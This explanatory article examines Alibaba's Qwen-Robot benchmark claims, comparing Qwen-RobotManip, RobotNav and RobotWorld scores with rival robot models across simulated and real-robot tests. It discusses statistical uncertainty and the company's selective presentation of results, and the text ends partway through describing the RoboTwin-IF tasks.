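# Qwen-Robot benchmark results against rival robot foundation models

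## What Alibaba claimed and how robot models are tested

Qwen-Robot is a suite of three AI models for robots from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen language models. Alibaba launched it on 16 June 2026, and *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* (Chen, 2026) reported that day that it was the company's first such suite. Such models are called robot foundation models. They learn from data on many robots and tasks, and are meant to adapt to new ones. The older approach is to program a robot for one job, but that robot tends to fail when the objects, surroundings or instructions change.

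In its press release, published by Mid-East.info as *Entering the Physical AI Era*, Alibaba credited the three models with "industry-leading performance across dozens of authoritative robotics benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. Alibaba named only one in the release, RoboChallenge, a contest on real robots in which its object-handling model came first. It did not explain whether "industry-leading" means first on every test or near the top. Alibaba also claimed a three-fold improvement over the best earlier model at carrying skills from one embodiment (a particular robot body, with its own arms, joints and cameras) to another. The tests behind these claims appear in three technical reports, one for each model.

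Qwen-RobotManip is a vision-language-action model (VLA) for handling objects. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Yuan, Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Base version and a Context version, whose input also includes what the robot did earlier in the same trial.

Qwen-RobotNav moves a robot, or in some tests a car, from place to place. Zhang, Zhou, Yin and colleagues trained it to output the next eight points of a path, each with a position and a heading (*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, 2026).

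Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene. It outputs its prediction as video and does not move a robot itself. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the prediction as a function, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), where s(t) is what the camera shows now, a(t) is an action and s(t+1) is what the camera should show next. In Qwen-RobotWorld, the action is an ordinary sentence, such as an instruction to pick up a cup.

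### From camera image to score

A VLA works in a loop. The robot's cameras take images, and the model processes them together with the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. It outputs a short sequence of movements for the arms and their end-effectors (the working end of each arm, usually a gripper). The robot carries out the sequence, the cameras take new images, and the loop repeats until the robot finishes the task or the trial ends. Small errors can build up from one loop to the next. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left may knock a cup over, and the next images then show a scene that was not in the model's training data.

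Before most tests, researchers fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on examples from the robot or benchmark that the test will use. Yuan and colleagues train one copy of Qwen-RobotManip on all of a benchmark's example demonstrations together, so that a single model can do every task in that benchmark. The amount of data varies a lot. For one of their real two-armed robots, they used 22.9 hours of demonstrations in which people steered the arms remotely. For another, they used 130 demonstrations across five tasks. A published score therefore depends on both the pretrained model and its fine-tuning, and someone who fine-tunes the same model for longer, or on other examples, may well get a different score.

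A zero-shot test gives the model no training examples from the target task or robot. This is stricter than skipping fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report Qwen-RobotNav's results without task-specific fine-tuning, but its main training data included about 5.6 million samples from R2R and RxR, two benchmarks for following route directions, and about 1.5 million from EVT-Bench, a benchmark for following a person. They tested the model on all three. The R2R and RxR test routes run through buildings that training left out, but the style of direction and the simulator had appeared in training. Their driving test on AlpaSim is fully zero-shot, because they trained the model on none of its scenes.

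A test is in-distribution when its scenes and tasks resemble the fine-tuning examples. LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is usually an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test changes the scenes, objects, instructions or robots. LIBERO-Plus, for instance, keeps LIBERO's fine-tuning examples but changes test conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting or the arm's starting pose.

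Yuan and colleagues argue that models can do well on in-distribution tests by memorizing recurring patterns, so these tests cannot separate a well-pretrained model from one that saw no robot data before fine-tuning. They treat out-of-distribution results as the proper measure. This makes practical sense, because a buyer's workshop will not look like any benchmark. But "out-of-distribution" can mean anything from a new background to a new robot arm, so readers can learn little about a test's difficulty from the label alone.

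The other big difference between tests is whether they use a simulator or real robots. In a simulator, software computes the physics and draws the camera images, so researchers can easily run many trials and give every model exactly the same scene. EBench, a simulated test of indoor tasks, has 794 test instances. But if the software models friction, soft cloth or a slipping grip incorrectly, the scores will be wrong too. Tests on real robots avoid this problem, but somebody has to reset the table after every attempt. Yuan and colleagues ran five or ten trials per task on their own real robots.

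Samples that small make single results unreliable. If a model's true success rate is p, the rate measured over n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is about 16 percentage points for ten trials and just under 2 points for 794. Two equally good models could easily finish 20 points apart on one ten-trial task, though averages over many tasks are more reliable.

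### Success rate and process score

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. A process score gives partial credit for the steps that the robot completed. One of the real-robot tasks that Yuan and colleagues set has four steps: open a drawer, put a block in, put a second block in, close the drawer. Suppose a robot manages three steps and then fails to close the drawer. For the success rate, that trial counts as 0. If each step is worth 25 points, its process score is 75 out of 100. (Equal points are an assumption made here for simplicity; each benchmark sets its own.)

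The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A finishes the drawer task in three trials out of ten and freezes at the start of the other seven. Its success rate is 30% and its average process score is 30. Model B completes the first three steps in all ten trials but never closes the drawer, so its success rate is 0% and its average process score is 75. A user who needs the task finished now would choose A, but an engineer with time for more fine-tuning might prefer B because it has only one fault to fix.

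The label "average success" can also mislead. For the drawer task, Yuan and colleagues use it for an average over the four steps, which is closer to a process score than a success rate.

Navigation benchmarks also use success rates, counting a run as successful if the robot stops close enough to the goal. They often add a second measure that penalizes detours. Qwen-RobotWorld is a video model and doesn't complete tasks, so its benchmarks grade the clips it generates, partly using other AI models as judges.

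### The benchmarks behind the claim

The table lists every named benchmark with a Qwen-Robot model score in the three reports. It identifies each benchmark's designers by first author and year, or by organisation, following the credits in the reports.

| Qwen model | Benchmark | What it tests | Simulated or real | Designer | Who ran Qwen's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotManip | LIBERO | One-armed tabletop tasks | Simulated | Liu and others, 2023 | Alibaba |
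| RobotManip | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change | Simulated | Fei and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
| RobotManip | RoboTwin | 50 two-armed tasks | Simulated | Mu and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
| RobotManip | RoboTwin-Clean2Rand | RoboTwin tasks in varied scenes after fine-tuning on plain ones | Simulated | A setting on top of Mu's RoboTwin | Alibaba |
| RobotManip | RoboTwin-IF | Obeying new wordings when several actions are possible | Simulated | Alibaba | Alibaba |
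| RobotManip | RoboTwin-XE | RoboTwin tasks on arms absent from fine-tuning | Simulated | Alibaba | Alibaba |
| RobotManip | RoboCasa365 | Kitchen tasks, from single skills to long sequences | Simulated | Nasiriany and others, 2026 | Alibaba |
| RobotManip | EBench | 26 types of indoor task on a mobile two-armed robot | Simulated | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026 | Alibaba |
| RobotManip | RoboChallenge Table30 v1 | 30 handling tasks on four types of robot | Real | RoboChallenge | RoboChallenge |
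| RobotNav | VLN-CE R2R | Following short route directions indoors | Simulated | Krantz and others, 2020 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | VLN-CE RxR | Following longer, denser directions | Simulated | Ku and others, 2020 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | VLNVerse | Detailed and vague directions, with realistic body physics | Simulated | Lin and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | VLN-PE | R2R directions, with falls counted | Simulated | Wang and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
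| RobotNav | MP3D object search | Finding an object from a fixed list of categories | Simulated | Scenes by Chang and others, 2017 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | HM3D object search | The same, in another set of buildings | Simulated | Scenes by Ramakrishnan and others, 2021 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | HM3D-OVON | Finding objects outside a fixed list | Simulated | Yokoyama and others, 2024 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | EVT-Bench | Following one described person | Simulated | Wang and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
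| RobotNav | HM-EQA | Exploring a building to answer a question | Simulated | Ren and others, 2024 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | MT-EQA | A further set of such questions | Simulated | Not named | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | EXPRESS-Bench | Such questions, with the exploration graded too | Simulated | Jiang and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
| RobotNav | NAVSIM | Planning a car's path | Simulated | Not named | Alibaba |
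| RobotNav | AlpaSim | Driving through 920 scenarios | Simulated | Not named | Alibaba |
| RobotWorld | EWMBench | Motion, scene and meaning in robot clips | Generated video | Yue and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
| RobotWorld | DreamGen Bench | Obedience to instructions and physics in clips of one robot | Generated video | Zhou and others, 2025 | Alibaba |
| RobotWorld | PBench | Physical understanding and picture quality | Generated video | Nvidia, 2025 | Alibaba |
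| RobotWorld | WorldModelBench | Instructions, common sense and physics in 350 cases | Generated video | Li and others, 2025 | Alibaba |

That makes 26: nine for Qwen-RobotManip, thirteen for Qwen-RobotNav and four for Qwen-RobotWorld. "Dozens" means at least 24, so 26 just qualifies. If the four RoboTwin tests count as one, and so do the two LIBERO tests and the pair of R2R and RxR, the total falls to 21, which is too few for "dozens". Alibaba also ran four unnamed sets of tasks on its own real robots, and adding those to the 26 would make 30.

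However, Alibaba claimed to lead on dozens of benchmarks, not just to have been tested on them. By its own figures, another model came first on AlpaSim, PBench and WorldModelBench, so Alibaba led on at most 23, one short of two dozen.

Only one row of the table covers trials that an outside party ran on real robots. Laboratories in this field normally run simulated benchmarks themselves. This does not make the scores wrong, but it leaves the laboratory many small choices, such as how long to fine-tune and which saved copy of the model to report. Alibaba itself designed two of the benchmarks, including RoboTwin-XE, the test behind the three-fold claim. Gengze Zhou, a project lead on Qwen-RobotNav, is also an author of the VLNVerse benchmark. In the three question-answering benchmarks, a separate general-purpose Qwen model did the planning, so those scores reflect two models working together.

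### The rival models

- Physical Intelligence, an American company, makes π0 and its successor π0.5, both VLAs. Alibaba measures Qwen-RobotManip against π0.5 more than against any other model.
- Nvidia makes GR00T, a series of VLAs aimed at humanoid robots, and Cosmos, a family of world models.
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini Robotics, a VLA that grew out of its Gemini models. Alibaba's comparison tables contain no score for it. Google DeepMind enters them only through Veo 3, a general video generator.
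- The main Chinese models are the InternVLA series from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Being-H0.7, DM0, the video model GigaWorld and the ABot models. ABot-N0, for navigation, comes from the computer-vision laboratory of Amap, which is Alibaba's own mapping service.

### What Alibaba released

Each of the three models has a public technical report. The title pages for Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav link to code repositories on GitHub, while the one for Qwen-RobotWorld links only to a blog post. Yuan and colleagues write that they release the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, for both versions of Qwen-RobotManip. Alibaba's press release, as published on Mid-East.info, mentions neither code nor weights, but it announces a pilot with selected robotics customers of Alibaba Cloud.

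The phrase "open source" causes some of the confusion in press accounts. The press release and *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列*, a launch-day report in Chinese by Li Jia (李佳), used it to describe the data Alibaba trained Qwen-RobotManip on, not the model itself. That description is only partly right. The robot recordings and videos of human hands were all open, but Yuan and colleagues also included image-and-text examples, some of which were proprietary.

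The launch documents show that Alibaba intended to publish code for two of the models and weights for at least Qwen-RobotManip. The title-page links do not show when the files were uploaded, so it is unclear when outsiders could first download either. The date matters because without the weights, nobody outside Alibaba could rerun the 25 benchmarks that Alibaba ran itself.

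## Object handling in simulation: familiar and changed conditions

Eight of the nine benchmarks for Qwen-RobotManip run in a simulator. Two of them, LIBERO and RoboTwin, are standard tests whose scenes closely resemble the fine-tuning examples. Four others (LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, RoboCasa365 and EBench) change something between fine-tuning and testing. Alibaba designed the remaining two, RoboTwin-IF and RoboTwin-XE.

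According to Alibaba's figures, Qwen-RobotManip came first or joint first on LIBERO, RoboTwin and all four tests with changed conditions, but its margins varied widely. It tied on LIBERO, beat its closest rival by 2.7 percentage points on RoboCasa365, and led by 21.5 points on the hardest setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand.

### The standard tests: LIBERO and RoboTwin

In LIBERO, a single arm works at a table on tasks such as finding the black bowl beside a box of cookies and moving it to a plate. The usual test has four suites of tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026), an outside evaluation of robot models, used 500 trials per suite, or 2,000 in all. RoboTwin's two-armed tasks come in an Easy mode with plain scenes and a Hard mode that varies the background, the objects and the layout.

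The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Model | LIBERO | RoboTwin Easy | RoboTwin Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip, Context | 99.2 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, Base | 99.1 | 93.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip without robot pretraining | 98.2 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Being-H0.7 | 99.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| StarVLA (no robot pretraining) | 98.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
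| π0.5 | 97.6 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 94.4 | 65.9 | 58.4 |

The top LIBERO scores are almost at the maximum. A score of 99.2 means 16 failures in 2,000 trials, and π0.5's 97.6 means 48. On RoboTwin, the Context version is clearly ahead of Being-H0.7, by 3.5 points on Easy and 4.4 on Hard. The Hard setting adds little difficulty in this comparison. The Context version and StarVLA both scored slightly higher on it than on Easy, probably because their fine-tuning examples already included varied scenes.

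Yuan and colleagues base their case against in-distribution tests mainly on the Qwen version that skipped robot pretraining. They label it "scratch", although it started from Qwen3.5-4B, a general model for images and text, and was then trained directly on the benchmark's demonstrations. On LIBERO it scored 0.9 points lower than the Base version, which had first trained on about 38,100 hours of real and synthetic manipulation data. Such a small gap after that much training suggests that LIBERO is a poor measure of what pretraining adds. They also pretrained models on growing shares of their data. More data did not clearly improve results on plain RoboTwin scenes, but it helped when the scenes changed.

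The argument is a little weaker for RoboTwin, where robot pretraining raised Qwen's Easy score from 88.7 to 93.4, removing about two fifths of the failures. Still, π0.5, which had extensive robot pretraining, scored six points below the Qwen version that had none, so a model's rank on RoboTwin is a poor guide to its pretraining.

StarVLA supplies the report's most dramatic example. Yuan and colleagues set its 85.7 on RoboTwin Easy against the 10.6 it scored on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where the scenes differ from those in fine-tuning. This overstates the effect of the new scenes, because the two scores evidently come from different fine-tuning. For RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Alibaba fine-tuned every model on plain scenes only, and StarVLA then scored 58.1 on Easy. So about 28 of the 75 lost points had gone before anything in the test scene changed. The rest of the fall, from 58.1 to 10.6, is still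 a collapse. (StarVLA is a codebase for building VLAs, and *StarVLA* (2026) covers several variants. Alibaba does not identify the one it tested. On 24 simulated humanoid tasks, two of the variants scored 48.8% and 47.8%, so the choice may not matter much.)

Stronger evidence came from outside Alibaba, eight months before the Qwen-Robot launch. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs that could already do LIBERO tasks, changing one test condition at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, an open model, completed 97.1% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6% with a different starting pose.

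They then deleted the instruction altogether, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one LIBERO suite barely changed. In another experiment, they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. When targets were swapped like this, success dropped almost to zero, and the models still tended to carry out the original task. So a model can score 97% on LIBERO largely by remembering which movement goes with which scene.

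### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues turned their experiments into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on the original LIBERO demonstrations and then tested it under all seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent. "No pretraining" again means the Qwen version without robot pretraining.

| What changes | π0.5 | Being-H0.7 | Qwen, no pretraining | Qwen, Base | Qwen, Context |
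|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: distance (up to twice as far), position or angle | 78.4 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 87.2 | 89.9 |
| Robot: starting position of the arm's joints | 73.6 | 59.0 | 44.9 | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| Language: a reworded instruction | 80.8 | 82.8 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 86.5 |
| Light: colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| Background: textures of walls, table or floor | 94.1 | 90.0 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
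| Noise: blur and other camera faults | 89.0 | 93.5 | 84.4 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Layout: extra objects, or a target that has moved | 84.5 | 88.5 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| **Total** | **84.4** | **84.8** | **78.3** | **89.0** | **91.4** |

The Context version leads π0.5 by 7.0 points and Being-H0.7, the best rival in Alibaba's table, by 6.6. With one trial for each of the 10,030 tasks, as in *RoboSeed*, the standard error of each score is below 0.4 points, so these leads are too large to be due to chance.

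Nearly half of Qwen's lead over π0.5 comes from changes to the camera and the starting pose, the two changes that hurt models most in the experiments by Fei and colleagues. Robot pretraining also matters most for these two changes. Without it, Qwen scored 44.9 on starting poses, against 75.5 for the Base version. On lighting and backgrounds, the two versions scored within about two points of each other, so general training on images and text seems to cover most of what a model needs there.

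The language scores are harder to interpret. StarVLA has the highest in Alibaba's full table, at 88.5, followed by Qwen without robot pretraining, and both beat the two fully trained versions of Qwen. But rewording an instruction does not affect a model that ignores instructions, and Fei and colleagues concluded that several of their models largely ignored them. A high score could therefore reflect either good comprehension or none. Alibaba's own test, RoboTwin-IF, is meant to distinguish between the two.

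Qwen's score of 91.4 is more impressive because the model was not fine-tuned on altered scenes, which would have made the benchmark easier. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples of such scenes, its total rose from 67.9 to 79.5.

Alibaba's table omits the GR00T models and RLDX-1, a VLA that appears in Alibaba's RoboCasa365 comparison. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), published the month before Alibaba's launch, lists scores of 86.7 for RLDX-1, 86.5 for π0.5, 72.6 for GR00T N1.6 and 66.3 for GR00T N1.5. Against these figures, the Context version's lead shrinks to 4.7 points over RLDX-1 and 4.9 over π0.5.

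A third source, *ΔWAM* (2026), implies a score of 85.7 for π0.5, so reported scores for the same model on the same test range from 84.4 to 86.5. That spread is too wide for chance and probably reflects different fine-tuning. Qwen's Base version also varies, scoring 89.0 in Alibaba's main comparison and 90.1 in a later experiment in the same report. A difference of one or two points on LIBERO-Plus therefore means little. The Context version's lead is well above that range, but the Base version's 2.3-point lead over RLDX-1 is only slightly above it.

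### RoboTwin-Clean2Rand: from plain scenes to messy ones

The name stands for "clean to randomized". Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on RoboTwin demonstrations with a white background, default lighting, a fixed table height and no stray objects. They then varied the background, lighting, clutter and table height separately, and all four at once in the Hard setting.

| Model | Easy | Background | Light | Clutter | Height | Hard |
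|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip, Context | 84.7 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, Base | 73.2 | 74.6 | 68.4 | 61.3 | 71.0 | 62.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 |
| ABot-M0 | 70.7 | 56.5 | 68.8 | 46.0 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-RobotManip without robot pretraining | 71.6 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 24.6 | 63.6 | 22.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 43.6 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 27.1 | 39.0 | 20.7 |
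| StarVLA | 58.1 | 27.1 | 50.9 | 24.2 | 48.4 | 10.6 |

The Base version and π0.5 score almost the same in the plain scenes of the Easy setting, at 73.2 and 73.1. On Hard, the Base version keeps 86% of its Easy score and π0.5 keeps 66%, so the 14.7-point gap between them on Hard comes from the changed conditions.

The separate changes produce much smaller gaps, and π0.5 is slightly ahead when only the lighting changes. If each change multiplies a model's success rate by its own factor, the separate results can be combined to predict the score on Hard. Clutter, for instance, lowers π0.5 from 73.1 to 57.9, a factor of 0.79. Multiplying all four factors predicts 46.5 for π0.5 on Hard, close to the actual 47.9, and 56.6 for the Base version, six points below the actual 62.6. On this assumption, small separate advantages account for about 10 of the 14.7 points between the models on Hard, and the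 rest comes from the Base version coping better with combined changes than its separate results would suggest.

The Base version also did slightly better with random backgrounds than with the plain white one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that varied backgrounds were more familiar to the model than a blank wall because its pretraining data included many real rooms. If they are right, the background test is out-of-distribution only with respect to fine-tuning. The result is still useful, since pretraining is meant to give a model broad experience. But a good score may show that Qwen had seen similar conditions before, rather than that it can handle new ones.

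GR00T N1.7 is the newest Nvidia model in Alibaba's tables, and it does badly here. Most of its deficit appears even in plain scenes, where it trails π0.5 by almost 30 points. The cause could be the model itself or how Alibaba fine-tuned it, and there is no score from Nvidia on this test to compare with Alibaba's.

The Qwen rows above are for joint control, in which the model outputs positions for the arm's joints. Alibaba also tested both versions with end-effector control, in which the model outputs movements of the gripper. With this method, the Context version scored 64.0 on Hard and the Base version scored 60.8. Alibaba's headline figure of 69.4 is the best of four Qwen results, while each rival has only one result. The lowest of the four is still 12.9 points above π0.5's score.

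### RoboCasa365: kitchen tasks

RoboCasa365 is the hardest of these tests, and Qwen's lead is least secure on it. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) simulates 2,500 kitchens by combining 50 floor plans, copied from American homes for sale, with 50 styles of fittings. The robot is a single arm on a wheeled base. Of the 365 tasks, 65 are "atomic", which means they need one skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob. The other 300 are "composite" and need several skills in sequence.

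The test uses 50 of these tasks, in three groups:

- 18 atomic tasks.
- 16 "composite-seen" tasks, which are in the training data. The longest has 15 steps.
- 16 "composite-unseen" tasks, which are absent from the training data.

For their own comparison, Nasiriany and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 human demonstrations, 100 for each of 300 tasks. The composite-unseen tasks were not among the 300, so that part of the test is zero-shot.

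| Model | Total | Atomic | Composite-seen | Composite-unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip, Base | 35.9 | 68.6 | 20.1 | 14.9 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, Context | 33.8 | 63.9 | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| RLDX-1, in Alibaba's table | 33.2 | 63.0 | 27.5 | 5.4 |
| RLDX-1, in its developers' report | 32.1 | 67.3 | 19.0 | 5.6 |
| GR00T N1.5, in Alibaba's table | 23.9 | 50.7 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| GR00T N1.6, in Alibaba's table | 21.9 | 51.1 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
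| π0.5 | 16.9 | 39.6 | 7.1 | 1.2 |

The total is an average over the 50 tasks, so each group counts in proportion to its size. For Qwen's Base version:

(18 × 68.6 + 16 × 20.1 + 16 × 14.9) / 50 = (1,234.8 + 321.6 + 238.4) / 50 = 35.9

More than two thirds of that total comes from the atomic tasks. On tasks with several steps, Qwen still fails at least four times out of five.

In its summary of results, Alibaba stresses the 19.0-point lead over π0.5, one of the weaker models on this test. RLDX-1 is much closer, at 33.2. In Alibaba's table, RLDX-1 beats both Qwen versions on composite-seen tasks, by 7.4 points over the Base version and 4.9 over the Context version. Using the same weights, atomic tasks add 2.0 points to the Base version's 2.7-point overall lead over RLDX-1, composite-unseen tasks add 3.0, and composite-seen tasks subtract 2.4.

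On the scores that RLDX-1's developers published, however, Qwen's Base version leads in all three groups, including composite-seen by 1.1 points, and its total lead is 3.8. It is unclear why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, Qwen's 14.9 in the composite-unseen group is more than two and a half times RLDX-1's score. This is the best evidence in the RoboCasa365 results that Qwen can combine skills in ways it has not practised.

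The overall lead is less certain. Alibaba does not give its number of trials. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reran several models on the same 50 tasks, used 1,000 trials per model. With that many trials, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2 points, so a 2.7-point lead could easily be due to chance. RLDX-1 scored 35.0 in that rerun, 36.0 on the benchmark's official leaderboard according to the same paper, and 35.6 over 250 trials in *PhyAgentOS* (2026). By any of these figures, Qwen and RLDX-1 are practically level. Both are now well behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which has 57.4 on the leaderboard according to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026).

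Yuan and colleagues describe the composite-unseen tasks as taking place in out-of-distribution scenes, but in Nasiriany and colleagues' comparison, only the tasks were new, and the kitchens were those used in training. If Alibaba also tested in the training kitchens, Qwen's 14.9 measures performance on new tasks in familiar scenes. If it used other kitchens, Qwen faced a harder test than π0.5 did, and the two scores are not comparable.

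Moving to new kitchens could lower scores considerably. GR00T N1.5 averaged 20.0 in the training kitchens. In another experiment, Nasiriany and colleagues tested it in ten kitchens for which it had no demonstrations. It averaged 15.1 there, and its score on composite-seen tasks fell from 9.6 to 0.0. This isn't a clean comparison, because the training data for that experiment also included 1,615 hours of synthetic demonstrations of uneven quality. After further training on 500 demonstrations of every test task, the same model reached 51.1 in those ten kitchens. That is far above Qwen's 35.9, but the procedure was much easier, so the two scores should not be compared.

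### EBench: a two-armed robot on wheels

EBench runs in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator and has three parts: fiddly work at a table, picking up and placing objects while driving around, and long tasks with many steps. One fine-tuned copy of each Qwen version did all the tasks. Each entry below gives the success rate in per cent, then EBench's process score out of 100.

| Part | Qwen, Base | Qwen, Context | π0.5 | Other rival with the highest success rate |
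|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table top | 50.0 / 70 | 49.3 / 56 | 12.9 / 32 | π0, 15.7 / 30 |
| Pick and place | 56.5 / 60 | 55.0 / 66 | 45.0 / 50 | X-VLA, 50.0 / 54 |
| Long tasks | 29.9 / 55 | 26.6 / 55 | 18.1 / 39 | InternVLA-A1, 17.9 / 46 |
| Overall | 45.6 / 60 | 43.6 / 59 | 27.1 / 41 | InternVLA-A1, 23.9 / 36 |

The Base version leads π0.5 by 18.5 points overall. With 794 test cases, and assuming one trial for each, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's advantage over its rivals varies by task. It succeeds more than three times as often as any rival on tabletop tasks, but the older X-VLA model is only 6.5 points behind on pick-and-place tasks.

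On long tasks, the Base version finishes fewer than a third of its trials but has a process score of 55 out of 100, so it often completes much of a task before failing. InternVLA-A1 scores 46 on these tasks and π0.5 scores 39, although they finish about equally often. On tabletop tasks, the Base and Context versions have almost the same success rate, but the Base version's process score is 14 points higher. If a completed task earns the full 100 points, the Base version averaged about 40 points on failed trials and the Context version about 13.

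EBench changes the background, the instruction or the objects, and a "mix" setting changes all three together. π0.5 succeeds in 34.6% of cases when only the background changes and 23.3% in the mix. Qwen's Base version scores 45.3% and 46.8%, so its lead grows from 10.7 points to 23.5. If the 794 cases are split evenly among the four settings, each has about 200, and the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points. The small rise in Qwen's score is therefore noise, but at least some of the growth in its lead is probably real. On RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Qwen's lead was also largest when everything changed at once. Yuan and colleagues give no EBench score for unchanged scenes, so we can't tell how much the changes lower Qwen's success rate.

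### Two versions behind the headline margins

Alibaba Cloud's blog post *Qwen-RobotManip* lists the model's best results together: 91.4 on LIBERO-Plus, 69.4 on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand Hard, 14.9 on RoboCasa365's composite-unseen tasks and 45.6 on EBench. The post does not mention that these results come from two versions of the model. The first two are from the Context version and the last two are from the Base version, which also achieved the RoboCasa365 total of 35.9 in the technical report.

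| Benchmark | Base's lead over π0.5 | Context's lead over π0.5 | Version in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 4.6 | 7.0 | Context |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, Hard | 14.7 | 21.5 | Context |
| RoboCasa365, total | 19.0 | 16.9 | Base |
| EBench | 18.5 | 16.5 | Base |
| Average | 14.2 | 15.5 | |

Taking the better Qwen version on each test gives an average lead over π0.5 of 16.5 points, one point more than the Context version alone and 2.3 more than the Base version alone. This selection favors Qwen slightly, but either version would have beaten π0.5 on all four tests. The choice of version matters more when scores are close, as on RoboCasa365, where the Context version's total is only 0.6 points above RLDX-1's.

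The mixing also matters to anyone who wants to use the model, because they have to pick a version before they know which will do better. The Context version did better on the two tests with fixed arms, and the Base version did better on the two with wheeled robots. With only four tests, this pattern may well be a coincidence, and the difference on EBench could be due to chance.

Alibaba Cloud was also selective about RoboCasa365. In its post, it claims that its model scored three times as high as the next best model, but that figure is rounded up from 2.8 and applies only to composite-unseen tasks. The post omits the total score, on which the model leads by 2.7 points.

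### Who produced the rival scores

Alibaba's report does not specify which rival scores the company produced itself and which it copied from other papers. The π0 row for LIBERO-Plus is identical in all eight columns to the one Fei and colleagues published, so Alibaba almost certainly copied it. Fei and colleagues did not test π0.5, and the source of that model's score of 84.4 is unclear. On RoboCasa365, the rows for π0 and π0.5 match those of Nasiriany and colleagues exactly.

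Other rows don't match the published figures. On RoboCasa365, Alibaba reports 23.9 for GR00T N1.5, while Nasiriany and colleagues report 20.0. For GR00T N1.6, Alibaba reports 21.9, while the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* gives 26.9. Alibaba may have run these models itself or used another source. Its figures are higher than the published ones for GR00T N1.5 and RLDX-1 but lower for GR00T N1.6, so there is no sign that it consistently understated rivals' scores.

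Alibaba probably ran every model on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, since it set up the test and describes fine-tuning them all on the same plain scenes. This would have given it control over how well each rival was prepared. π0.5's Easy score is level with the Base version's, which suggests that Alibaba prepared it properly. No similar comparison is available for EBench. Shanghai AI Laboratory designed that benchmark and also makes InternVLA-A1, which scored only 23.9, so designing the test gave the laboratory no visible advantage.

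Copying a rival's score is normal practice and avoids any suspicion that Alibaba handicapped a competitor, but the rival may have had less training than the new model. Nasiriany and colleagues warn that their ranking could depend on computing power, data mix and which parts of each model they fine-tuned. π0.5's copied score on RoboCasa365 is 16.9, but the model scored 26.7 when *Toward Agentic Robotics* reran it on all 50 tasks with an interface that let it control the arm, base and torso. With the higher score, Qwen's lead over π0.5 would be 9.2 points, about half of the 19.0 that Alibaba reports.

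## Tests that Alibaba designed and ran itself

Alibaba chose the tasks, prepared the rival models and ran the trials for RoboTwin-IF, RoboTwin-XE and its real-robot comparisons. Outsiders designed the tasks in the simulated tests covered earlier, though Alibaba changed the settings in some of them. Qwen-RobotManip came first overall in each of Alibaba's own tests, and it beat π0.5 by 50 percentage points in one set of real-robot trials.

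### RoboTwin-IF: obeying the instruction

The reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus could not show whether a model ignores instructions. RoboTwin already had a setting with unfamiliar instructions, but *PriorVLA* (2026) says that these also just describe the same task in different words.

RoboTwin-IF (for "instruction following") puts several possible actions into one scene, so that only the instruction settles which is right. It has five groups of tasks:

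- Pick-Diverse-Object: four objects from a pool of 12 are on the table, and the robot must lift the one that the instruction names.
- Place-Relative: the robot must put one named object beside or on top of another, with one to three other objects nearby.
- Operate-Mic-Drawer: one arm must open a drawer and the other must put a microphone inside. Some instructions also specify which arm does what.
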